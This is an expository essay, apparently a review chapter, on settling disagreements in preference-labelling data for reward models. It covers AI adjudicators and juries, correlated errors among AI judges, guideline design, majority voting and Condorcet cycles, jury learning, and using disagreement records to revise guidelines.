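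On triplets, the adjudicator beat all three voting rules in five of twelve comparisons. With the middle-sized models, it did worse than the best single annotator on all four datasets. Replacing that adjudicator with a much smaller model that reasons at length before answering recovered most of the loss, so model size was a poor guide to choosing an adjudicator. On quadruples, the adjudicator won all six comparisons. Its best result was an F1 score (which combines missed and false findings) of 40.5% on restaurant reviews, against 27.3% for the best voting rule.

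The success on quadruples probably overstates what an AI adjudicator could do for preference pairs. Annotators can describe the same opinion in slightly different words, and a strict vote then discards it for lack of a match, which can't happen when they simply choose A or B. The adjudicator could also write labels that nobody had proposed, and the researchers had tuned its instructions on human-labelled examples, so part of its advantage may come from making a well-prepared second attempt at the task. Since the annotators were also AI models, the study doesn't show how well an AI model settles disputes between people.

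Discussion among AI models has produced larger gains on a task closer to checking answers for errors. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked panels of models to find the faulty steps in 200 long solutions to competition mathematics problems. Each juror first listed the faults it found, with evidence, without seeing the other lists. A moderator then ran a debate, choosing who spoke next and which disagreement to address. The researchers showed the moderator only the discussion, not the problem or the solution, so that it wouldn't become an extra juror while also controlling the debate. They didn't test whether this helped.

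Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after deliberating together, on a measure that balances catching faulty steps against leaving good ones alone. The best single copy scored about 69. Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 73.7 and cost $79 for the whole set, compared with $12 for the three copies. GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, and adding four other models barely improved on that.

Majority voting scored 9 to 26 points below deliberation. It caught only 38–63% of the faulty steps, since jurors rarely flagged exactly the same ones. But a union, which counts every step that any juror flagged, did nearly as well as deliberation and beat it on two of the six panels. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from pooling independent findings. Their consensus rule also pools findings, because it includes any fault that one juror raised and nobody contested.

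This fits the evidence from human reviewers, where one report of a fracture or a factual error was often enough to justify a check. Cecil and Freedman's AI judge was useful for the same reason. A union doesn't show whether A or B is better, but a reviewer can use it as a list of possible errors in each answer. The error descriptions also seem to help. When Wang and colleagues asked a model to redo 877 solutions that a jury had flagged, it got 76.2% right when given a description of the supposed faults and their severity, and 71.2% when given only their locations.

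A team that lets an AI model make the final decision also has to choose which model. Changing the moderator moved the open-model juries' scores by about three points when the jury deliberated, and by about six when one model merged the lists without deliberation.

### When AI judges agree with one another

A unanimous panel of AI judges is strong evidence only if its members tend to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) measured how far their errors overlap in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven companies and the effective-votes formula also used for human panels with shared errors. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. The panel chose the right answer 92.7% of the time, and Dawid–Skene weighting didn't help. Its best member alone was right 95.5% of the time, and independent judges with the same individual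 accuracies would have reached 99.5%.

Kohli also used sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts differed from the human majority. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these items were ambiguous, and the majority of 100 people isn't always right, so 9.1% may overstate the judges' error rate. But ambiguity explained only a minority of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

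Better models won't necessarily fix this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of the overlap between accurate models may come from mistakes in the answer key, since models that gave the same correct answer would be marked wrong together. But Kim and colleagues also found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

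*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasts, suggests that models resemble one another because they learn from much of the same internet text, are trained similarly on human feedback and have similar designs. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they look, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

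Repeated runs of one model can still be useful, as the gpt-oss jury shows. Pooling the runs catches faults that some of them miss by chance, but not faults that the model never detects.

Agreement among AI judges therefore shows mainly that another AI judge would probably give the same label. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* reports that when other AI judges relabelled its data, 91.7% of the preferences kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed, but it states that this doesn't replace validation by legal experts.

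To find errors that the AI judges share, a team has to have people check some of the pairs on which all the judges agree. It could draw 200 of these pairs at random and ask qualified people to judge them using reliable sources, without seeing the AI verdicts. The sample would contain about 18 errors if 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, but probably none if the judges' errors were independent. People make mistakes too, so the team should investigate each mismatch before counting it against the judges.

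Several people should judge each pair where the choice depends on taste. If they split evenly on a pair where the AI panel was unanimous, the panel's models share a preference, and using their label would pass it on to the reward model.

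## Who should decide when the disagreement is about taste or values?

In some pairs of answers, there is no error for an expert or an AI judge to find. Suppose a best man asks an assistant for a joke about the Catholic Church to open his wedding speech. The first answer politely declines to joke about religion and offers a joke about marriage instead. The second tells a mild joke about the length of the service and suggests checking it with the couple first. Two of five labellers prefer the first answer and three prefer the second.

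Rereading the answers won't settle this disagreement, because all five labellers understood them. A senior reviewer could apply the developer's policy on religious humour, the team could go with the majority, or it could record the 3–2 split without resolving it. Whether the two dissenters made a mistake depends on what the team had asked them to do.

### Two kinds of guidelines

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines set out one view for annotators to apply, while descriptive guidelines have annotators give their own.

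Suppose the guidelines include a rule that mild humour is better than a refusal unless the joke insults believers. The two labellers who chose the refusal then either overlooked the rule or took the joke as an insult, and a reviewer can find out which. If the team had instead asked "Which answer do you personally prefer?", the same two votes would accurately reflect those labellers' preferences, barring a slip such as a wrong click. A team that never chose between setting a rule and asking for personal preferences has no basis for calling the minority wrong. It can't treat the votes as an opinion survey either, because some labellers may have been guessing what the developer wanted.

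Röttger and colleagues tested how much the guidelines matter. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
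| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group is the most relevant to preference labelling, because an instruction to choose the more "helpful" answer is much closer to a short definition than to detailed guidelines. The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions, and the first and third groups didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. A team that gives labellers only the "helpful" instruction is therefore probably collecting personal opinions, even if it didn't intend to. The kappa of 0.78 shows that detailed rules can get people to apply one view, but not that the view is a good one.

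Both approaches take a lot of work to do properly. Prescriptive rules can run to hundreds of pages, as Facebook's rules for its moderators did in 2021. Descriptive labelling needs enough people to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people but covered only 15 texts.

### A senior reviewer with a published policy

The best argument for a senior reviewer here is consistency. If the developer has a policy on religious humour, a reviewer can apply it the same way to jokes about Catholics, Hindus and atheists. Outsiders can also read a written policy and argue that it is too strict, which is hard to do with a 3–2 vote by anonymous labellers.

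The obvious danger is that reviewers follow their own taste and call it policy. This is easiest when a policy contains several principles that pull in different directions. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the word "discretion" for the freedom that labellers have to decide which answer is better, and they propose a way to measure it. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one followed each principle better, or whether there was no clear difference. That sorts the pairs into three types:

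- In a consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, so the principles leave the labeller no discretion.
- In a conflict, principles favour different answers, and the labeller has to decide which principle matters more.
- In a case of indifference, no principle favours either answer, so the labeller can choose freely.

The wedding joke is a conflict, since "be helpful" favours telling it and a principle against causing offence would favour declining.

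Buyl and colleagues applied this to two publicly available safety datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. Principles conflicted on 15–20% of response pairs. For every two principles that conflicted, they counted how often the human label sided with each, then ranked all the principles using a method much like chess ratings. In Anthropic's data, the highest priorities were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. Thousands of separate choices by crowdworkers produced this order, which is unsurprising for data about harmlessness.

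Buyl and colleagues found that human labels went against a consensus of the principles on 28.9% of the consensus pairs in Anthropic's data and on 14–20% in the other dataset, depending on whether labellers were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. A "consensus" may consist of one principle that favours an answer and 20 that are neutral, so a labeller who disagrees for a good reason that isn't on the list counts as arbitrary. The measure also depends on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. When GPT-4o itself acted as the labeller, it departed from the consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect when the same model chooses the labels and determines the consensus.

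Ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Labellers who each independently pick the better answer 75% of the time would agree on about 63% of pairs, as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did. Each would pick the worse answer a quarter of the time, even without any unusual values.

The method is still useful for checking reviewers. A team could take the pairs on which its principles conflict and count how often each reviewer favours helpfulness. If one does so 80% of the time and another 40% on similar pairs, the label depends on which reviewer got the pair, and the policy needs an order of priority for those principles.

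Reviewers who apply a policy perfectly have no more legitimacy than the policy. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing a single view can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in the choice. Buyl and colleagues compare labellers to judges, who also have to weigh principles against one another. But legal precedents develop case by case, which leaves time to review and correct them, while a developer can copy a labelling decision into millions of conversations at once. Seniority in a labelling company doesn't make someone better qualified to decide which jokes about religion are acceptable. Reviewers can legitimately decide only if the public can read the rule they apply and people outside the company can challenge it.

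### A majority of whom?

A majority vote gives each of the five labellers equal weight, and seniority alone is not a good enough reason for a reviewer to overrule three of them about a joke.

However, the team decides who gets a vote. Buyl and colleagues point out that when OpenAI chose labellers for InstructGPT, one of its four criteria was how well they agreed with its own researchers. A majority vote among those labellers therefore partly reflects the researchers' own views.

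Recruitment can even reverse the result of a vote that gives every labeller equal weight. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians by the Merdeka Center, a polling organisation, about the privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups). Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysian respondents preferred equal treatment. If a team recruited three labellers at random from the Malay respondents, a majority would support the privileges 82% of the time. If it recruited them from the East Malaysian respondents, a majority would prefer equal treatment 72% of the time.

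The people most affected by an answer may be too few to win a majority vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which is about hate speech, cites an argument that the majority may be systematically wrong when a statement targets a group that is a minority among the annotators. This argument is most convincing when annotators have to judge whether the targeted group would find something hurtful, because that group's own reactions are then direct evidence. If the question is only which answer people like better, outvoting a group may be unfair to it, but the vote still measures what it was meant to measure.

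One way to deal with this is to choose the electorate openly. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that does so for toxic comments, using ratings by 17,280 people on a scale from 0 to 4. It works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment, from the text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to.
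2. The person running the system fills 12 jury seats by description, for example six women and six men, evenly divided by race.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and predicts every juror's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median jury's result as the verdict.

Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the study. In the original data, 74% of the annotators on a typical comment were White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, and their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. The original annotators had disagreed more than usual about most of those comments.

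Changing the jury accounts for only part of that 13.6%, because the comparison also changed the model. The jury system predicted even an ordinary group's average rating better than the standard classifier did (an average error of 0.27 points, compared with 0.41), so some verdicts would have changed even with the original mix of annotators. To isolate the effect of the jurors, the researchers would have had to run their own model with a jury that matched the original data.

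### Does the majority mean White men?

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, presents the 14% figure as the effect of changing the jury's composition. It also makes the stronger claim that majority voting typically defaults to a "Western, White, male perspective", and cites two papers for this, including *Jury Learning*.

Its data support only part of the claim. White annotators were a large majority, but the test data included more women (6,985) than men (6,077). The standard classifier, trained on combined ratings, also predicted women's ratings slightly better than men's:

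| Annotators | Standard classifier's average error |
|---|---|
| Women | 0.86 |
| Men | 0.94 |
| Asian | 0.83 |
| White | 0.87 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 |
| Black | 1.12 |

The classifier was clearly worst at predicting Black annotators' ratings, which is the kind of harm Munir and colleagues have in mind. But it did slightly better for Asian annotators than for White ones, even though Asian annotators were only about 7% of the total. A small group loses out under majority voting if its views differ from everyone else's, and a team has to measure that difference for each task.

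Demographic groups are also a crude guide to what people think. When Gordon and colleagues gave their model each annotator's demographic groups but not the annotator's identity, its average error was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. Adding identities lowered the error to 0.61. A Catholic juror may have a better idea than most of how a joke about the Church will be received, but can't speak for all Catholics.

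Jury learning still ends in an average or a majority vote, and somebody has to choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that this person could leave out a group that matters, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. The jurors' opinions are also only predictions. The main improvement is that outsiders can see who was on the jury. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If replacing one labeller would change the label on the wedding joke, the team shouldn't present that label as what people want.

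### Three labellers, three answers

Even a perfectly representative vote can fail to produce a winner. Add a third answer to the wedding example, in which the assistant first asks how religious the guests are, and suppose three labellers rank all three:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | Joke | Question | Refusal |
| Labeller 2 | Question | Refusal | Joke |
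| Labeller 3 | Refusal | Joke | Question |

Labeller 3 would rather the assistant refused, but thinks that if it is going to joke, it should do so without asking a question first. Two of the three labellers prefer the joke to the question, two prefer the question to the refusal, and two prefer the refusal to the joke. Whichever answer the team picks, a majority prefers one of the others. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the mathematician who also proved the jury theorem.

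No reward model can represent these majorities, because it would have to score the joke above the question and the question above the refusal. That puts the joke above the refusal, but the majority prefers the refusal. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, a set of scores can match every majority exactly when there is no such cycle. A Bradley–Terry model trained equally on all the votes in the table would give the three answers the same score and predict an even split on every pair, although the labellers divide two to one on each.

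Cycles are uncommon with three answers. If three labellers each ranked them at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Liu and colleagues get about 6% in a simulation that mixes the six possible rankings in random proportions. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Their proof allows some answers to be more popular than others, but it assumes that people draw their rankings at random. Real opinions have more structure. If each labeller ranked the answers by how close they came to that labeller's ideal level of caution, there could be no cycle. Labeller 3 breaks that pattern by ranking both extremes above the middle.

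When majority preferences form a cycle, whoever chooses which pairs labellers compare also decides which response wins. If labellers see only the joke and the refusal, most will prefer the refusal, but if they see only the question and the refusal, most will prefer the question.

A reward model can also go against the majority when there is no cycle. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two voters rank three options R, G, B and three rank them B, R, G. A majority prefers B to each of the others, but standard training produced a model that chose R almost every time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises the result that explains this: Bradley–Terry scores rank answers as a Borda count does, by the total votes each answer wins across its comparisons. R wins seven of its ten votes here and B wins six. R is arguably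 the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but a team would be wrong to think that choosing it followed the majority. Converting each pair to a majority label before training would put B on top.

### Keeping both views

The case for keeping the disagreement is that the two labellers who preferred the refusal did nothing wrong. If the team records the joke as the winner and drops their votes, it treats a reasonable view as an error.

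In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues argue that forcing a single winner hides answers that most people would accept. Their main evidence is that 79% of prompts had more than one majority-approved answer, but as explained earlier, random acceptance would produce a similar figure. A stricter count is also close to chance, since all three participants accepted at least two of the answers on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance alone.

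They also report that picking a single winner can change which answer looks best. Answers in position A won 57 prompts and answers in position B won 36, although B received more approvals overall (220 to 212). But 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place, so the tie-breaking rule could have created A's lead. If ties went to the earlier letter, for example, A would have won every tie it was in.

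Their way of asking the question is more persuasive than these figures. If the two labellers who preferred the refusal would also accept a mild joke, there is little to settle. If they find the joke unacceptable, while the other three would accept the refusal and its joke about marriage, the refusal is the only answer acceptable to all five, even though it lost the vote. A team can learn this by asking labellers whether they would accept the answer they didn't choose.

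The assistant still has to respond when the best man asks. Munir and colleagues faced the same problem in their review, where they had to either include or exclude each paper. They let papers through the first screening if two of three reviewers agreed, and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. Keeping every vote in the training data doesn't avoid the decision, because ordinary training can make a model almost always follow a modest majority preference.

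Alternatively, the assistant could vary its answers. Liu and colleagues analyse a training method, Nash learning from human feedback, that compares answers directly instead of scoring them. For the three-way cycle, it would train the assistant to joke, ask and refuse a third of the time each. This gives each view a share, but the assistant would treat identical requests differently, and a user who gets a refusal could ask again.

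On matters of taste, the user should usually decide. A best man writing a wedding speech can ask for a bolder joke or a safer one, and the labellers' votes matter mainly for the default he gets if he doesn't specify. A user's wishes count for less when an answer could harm someone outside the conversation, such as a pet whose owner asks how to hit it. In those cases the developer needs one rule for all users, and a published policy applied by accountable reviewers has a better claim to settle it than a vote among whoever was recruited.

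The team can choose one behaviour and still keep a record of the other view. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points to courts, where a majority of judges issues a binding ruling and the dissenters' opinions go on the record. For the wedding joke, the team would train the assistant on whichever answer it chose, and record the 3–2 vote and the two dissenters' reasons. If Catholic users later complained, the team would already know the objection.

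## How do disagreement records improve the guidelines?

The dissenters' reasons for their votes on the wedding joke can be useful even if no user complains, because similar reasons on other pairs may reveal a gap in the labelling guidelines. A disagreement record holds the votes, rationales, final decision and guideline version for one contested pair. A single record rarely justifies a new rule, but a team that reads fifty records of the same kind of dispute can often work out which instruction was missing.

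Suppose a user asks for a 100-word biography. Answer A is lively and has 108 words, while answer B is dull and has 97. The guidelines put following instructions first, so some labellers choose B. Others choose A because they think eight extra words don't matter. All of them read the answers carefully, but they had no instruction on how strictly to treat a word limit. A vote or a senior reviewer could settle this pair, but labellers would disagree again on the next pair with a word limit.

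### The revision loop

A team can use its records to improve the guidelines in six steps:

1. Store a record for every contested pair.
2. Group the records by cause, and set aside those that came from slips or differences in taste.
3. In each remaining group, look for a missing rule or for two rules that conflict.
4. Write a rule that settles the dispute, with examples on both sides of the line it draws.
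5. Test the rule on fresh pairs, preferably with labellers who didn't help to write it.
6. Relabel the old pairs that the rule affects.

The team might decide that an answer can exceed a word limit by up to 10%, unless the extra words would cause a problem. The 108-word biography would then pass and a 115-word one would fail. A 102-word answer would also fail if the user needed it for a form that cuts off text after 100 words. Borderline examples like these are more useful than a 300-word biography, which labellers would have rejected without a rule.

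One origin of this approach is Revolt, a crowdsourcing system that Chang, Amershi and Kamar introduced in 2017. It used disagreement among online workers to find ambiguous concepts and sharpen label definitions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites Revolt as an inspiration for its work, which replaces the online workers with AI models.

### What to put in the record

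| Field | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|
| The prompt, both answers and the order in which they appeared | To judge the pair again and to spot labellers who favour one side of the screen |
| Each labeller's vote and its strength, under a code instead of a name | To separate mild splits from strong ones and find labellers who keep disagreeing with the rest |
| Each labeller's rationale and the rule it relies on | To find labellers who cite one rule for opposite choices, or two rules that conflict |
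| The version of the guidelines in force | To find the labels that a later change affects |
| How the team settled the pair, and who decided | To compare votes, discussions and reviewers |
| The final decision and the reason for it | To give whoever drafts the new rule something to work from |
| The suspected cause | To group similar disputes |
| Any later label, with its date | To keep the old decision visible after relabelling |

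Teams can easily forget to record the guideline version because it seems obvious at the time. Without it, the team can't tell whether two labellers disagreed or just followed different instructions. The education project that He and colleagues studied saved copies of its guidelines with the labels from each stage, so they could later compare the early rules with the finished ones.

### Finding the disputes that share a cause

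Reading records at random is a slow way to find a missing rule. If 50 of MultiPref's roughly 3,900 contested pairs were disputes about word limits, a random sample of 100 would contain on average one or two of them, too few to notice a pattern. Searching the rationales for phrases such as "word limit" would be much faster.

A team can also rank items by how divided the votes were. He and colleagues use normalised vote entropy:

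$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of votes for label $c$, and $n$ is the number of voters. The numerator is zero when everyone agrees and grows as the votes spread over more labels. Dividing by $\log_2 n$ makes the score 1 when every voter chooses a different label.

If six voters split 3–2–1 among three labels, the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The numerator is then 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459 and the denominator is $\log_2 6$ = 2.585, so the score is 0.56.

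This version works badly for preference pairs with only two choices. An even split scores 1 with two labellers, 0.50 with four and 0.39 with six. A 2–1 vote scores 0.58 and would rank above a 2–2 vote. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of choices instead fixes this. With two choices that logarithm is 1, so every even split scores 1, a 2–1 vote scores 0.92 and a 3–1 vote 0.81.

Entropy measures only how divided the votes were. Two labellers who slightly prefer different answers get the same score as two who strongly prefer different ones, and a dispute about taste can score as high as one about an unclear rule. Entropy can be used to rank the records, but someone still has to read them to see why the labellers disagreed.

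### Should experts edit the rules or judge the cases?

He and colleagues compared three ways to use experts' time in the loop. The education project sorts what mathematics tutors say to students into 29 kinds of teaching move, plus "none". Two experts had written a first codebook, the equivalent of labelling guidelines, then refined it in weekly meetings for six months.

For the experiment, six AI models from different companies used the first codebook to label 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. The researchers looked for strong disagreement among the models and used it to choose where the experts should help. An AI model then revised the codebook with one of three kinds of input:

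- The experts edited rules that the AI model had rewritten.
- The experts answered the AI model's questions about what each label should cover, without seeing the utterances that had prompted the questions.
- The experts labelled difficult utterances and explained their choices, without seeing the AI models' labels.

To test each codebook, the six AI models used it to label 4,032 other utterances that the experts had already labelled. The accuracy figures below are averages over eight ways of combining the six models' labels. The ranges cover different versions of the same method.

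| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | | 53.4% |
| Revised by AI alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the AI model's rules | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled hard cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Refined by the experts over six months | about 300 hours, for the whole project | 57.8% |

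The AI model made no progress alone because disagreement shows that a boundary is unclear, but not where the experts want it. Asking the experts to edit its guesses barely helped. Asking them to judge cases worked best, and both found this less mentally demanding than answering questions, which they gave the maximum effort score of 7. But they also gave the questions the top score for raising distinctions they hadn't considered, so questions may be useful early in a project.

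Most of the improvement came where the AI models had disagreed. Labelling with reasons raised the F1 score from 0.295 to 0.568 for the ten labels they disagreed on most, and from 0.660 to 0.727 for the ten they disagreed on least. This fits the idea that disagreement is a good guide to where rules need work. However, the researchers didn't compare these results with what happens when experts explain randomly chosen utterances, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing cases by disagreement.

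He and colleagues say that their method can shorten months of codebook revision to days. That is too optimistic for a new project, because the two experts had finished their six months of work before they spent those three hours. By then they knew the data and had argued through many of the hard distinctions, so they had more to explain than a new team would.

The comparison with the six-month codebook also relied on AI annotators to apply every codebook. An AI model had written the revisions, so the winning version may have suited AI readers better than human ones. The study doesn't show that people would label more accurately with it. The experts also never rechecked labels they had agreed on, even when they later changed the rules, so some of the 4,032 test labels may follow old rules. That would count against the codebooks that reflect the experts' later thinking.

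Experts did better by deciding concrete cases and giving reasons than by editing general rules. Senior reviewers already do this when they settle contested preference pairs. If they include in their reasons the detail that decided each pair, the team can collect decisions on similar pairs and draft a rule from them with little extra work.

### Does agreement rise after a revision?

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) provides the evidence closest to preference labelling. It tests reward models that judge answers about images. For each pair of answers, three experts decided whether each answer was correct and chose the better one. In pilot rounds, some experts flagged details they couldn't determine from the image, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The revised instructions told them to look for major errors and major omissions,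 and explained what counted as major.

With a few paragraphs of instructions, unanimous agreement on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons that the paper counts as free of disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

But the annotators were also answering an easier question, because the new instructions defined "correct" as "free of major faults", so an answer with a small mistake could pass. If annotators approve more answers, they will agree more often by chance. Three people marking answers at random would be unanimous about 61% of the time if each approved 85% of them, and 75% of the time if each approved 91%. The experts certainly weren't answering at random, and the instruction to count omissions would have made them stricter. Still, a chance-corrected figure would have made the improvement easier to judge.

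Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, recorded what happened at each step of a longer revision. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. Three master's students looked for them in tweets about immigration and COVID-19, and met after each set to discuss their labels and refine the guidelines:

| Set | Tweets | What had changed | Krippendorff's alpha |
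|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | Students devised their own categories | 0.018 |
| 2 | 40 | They had to write out each premise and the conclusion | higher than in set 1 |
| 3 | 40 | The guidelines defined which controversial claims counted | 0.454 |
| 4 | 40 | Further refinement | 0.310 |

Agreement rose more sharply after the guidelines defined what counted as on topic. Before that, students could disagree about whether a tweet was on topic even when they agreed about its argument. Preference guidelines can have the same problem if they don't specify whether labellers should consider, for example, an answer's political slant.

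Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the fall in alpha on set 4 to one student, whose work deteriorated in streaks, particularly towards the end of sets. That explanation doesn't fit their figures very well. The same student agreed closely with one of the others on set 4 (a kappa of 0.746), so much of the disagreement must have involved the third student. Whatever the cause, the fall shows that alpha can change when the guidelines haven't got worse.

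The rise has other possible explanations too. The students gained practice and discussed their labels after every set, so they may have learned one another's habits as well as the rules. Each set also contained different tweets, and 40 tweets are too few for a precise estimate. In the final project, a different group of five annotators reached an alpha of 0.516, which suggests that the guidelines worked for other people. But the researchers had chosen the best available annotators by then, which would also have raised agreement.

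In a cleaner test, a team would randomly assign new labellers to the old or new guidelines and give both groups the same fresh pairs, much as Röttger and colleagues did with hate speech. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 63% to 75%, the team would need about 230 pairs per group if the groups labelled different pairs, and usually fewer if they labelled the same ones.

### Disagreement that survives better rules

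Good guidelines don't remove all disagreement. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) prepared seven datasets on subjects ranging from billing to medical privacy, each with detailed guidelines. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items from each dataset and asked about anything unclear. The researchers gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Five of the annotators then labelled each of the 1,500 items in a dataset.

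Fleiss' kappa after these revisions ranged from 0.39 to 0.84 on the six tasks where the researchers could calculate it:

| Task | Possible labels | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a text raises a medical privacy concern | 2 | 0.39 |
| Topic of a social text | 15 | 0.45 |
| Whether an image and a text are related | 3 | 0.56 |
| Attribution of an image | 3 | 0.59 |
| Type of product image | 24 | 0.81 |
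| Billing category | 31 | 0.84 |

The billing task had the most categories and the highest agreement, so a long list of options doesn't necessarily confuse labellers if the boundaries are clear.

Ke and colleagues say their revisions ensured that the remaining disagreement reflected real difficulty and not different readings of the rules, but a pilot of 50 items can't ensure that. If an ambiguity affected 1% of items, the pilot would have a 61% chance of missing it. The annotators might well have discovered it in the next 1,500 items, after the guidelines were final. It is better to keep recording disputes during the main project and check whether the new ones share a cause.

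### Everyone can agree on the wrong answer

A rule can raise agreement without making the labels better. Suppose again that labellers independently pick the better answer 75% of the time, and so agree on about 63% of pairs. The team then adds a rule to prefer the shorter answer. If labellers follow it perfectly, agreement rises to 100%. But if the shorter answer is better only half the time, the share of correct labels falls from 75% to 50%.

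Judged by agreement figures alone, this would look like a great success. Majority votes and senior reviewers wouldn't correct the mistake, because the labellers wouldn't disagree on any pairs. A reward model trained on the labels would learn to favour short answers, and its high accuracy on new labels made under the same rule would look like further evidence of success.

The 10% allowance for word limits is less absurd but has the same weakness. An allowance of 5% or 20% would probably produce just as much agreement. To choose between them, the team would have to ask people who set word limits which answers they would accept. More generally, it needs a test that doesn't depend on the new rule:

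- For facts, the team can use pairs in which the better answer is known.
- For instructions, it can ask the people who wrote the prompts whether the answers did what they wanted.
- For policy, the people responsible for the policy can check whether the rule gives the results they intended, including on cases they didn't have in mind when they wrote it.

He and colleagues used this kind of test when they measured accuracy against experts' labels instead of agreement among the AI models. The test still depends on the experts being right, but a rule that made every model choose the same wrong label would have scored badly.

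Even a sensible rule can cause new errors. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, had AI models mark names of diseases and other terms in medical abstracts. They compared the results with correct labels from people, then had an AI model write a rule to fix the most frequent type of error. Every rule took the form "IF a certain situation arises, THEN do this, EXCEPT in these cases."

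In one example, GPT-5 was missing conditions in lists, as in "patients with anemia, lymphadenopathy, rash". The new rule required it to mark each condition in such a list, except where the words described something else, such as a gene. Misses of this type fell from seven to one, and the revision also corrected five errors of another type. But the model began to mark some phrases it should not have marked.

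The revisions improved overall scores only slightly. On one of the three datasets, giving the AI models the original human guidelines raised their F1 scores by 0.23 to 0.27, and the later revisions added another 0.01 to 0.03. This may be partly because the researchers used just ten documents to find and fix errors, so they could easily have missed common problems. They calculated the final scores on 100 other documents, so the small gains are more believable than the drop from seven misses to one.

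Counting only the errors a rule was meant to fix would have hidden the new errors it caused. A preference team can avoid this by keeping a set of pairs with settled labels and having labellers judge some of them under each new version of the guidelines. If a rule about word limits changes the winner on a pair where both answers met the limit, labellers are probably applying the rule too broadly. Kim and colleagues used a similar safeguard by giving the AI model examples it had labelled correctly and telling it not to change them. They note that there is still no standard way to check the quality of guidelines.

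### Relabelling old pairs

After a rule changes, the old and new labels may contradict each other. A reward model trained on both would learn something between the two rules, as if labellers had disagreed about every pair that the change affects. Disagreement records help a team find these pairs, but they miss any pair whose labellers agreed under the old rule. For example, two labellers both rejected the 108-word biography, so the pair has no disagreement record, but its label is wrong under the new rule. The team must therefore also check pairs without records, just as the retina specialists reassessed every image that might have been affected when they changed a definition.

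If word limits affect 1% of a 10,000-pair dataset, the team has 100 pairs to relabel. With two labels per pair and five minutes per label, that takes about 17 hours. A change to a general principle, such as whether clarity matters more than detail, could affect most of the dataset and require far more relabelling.

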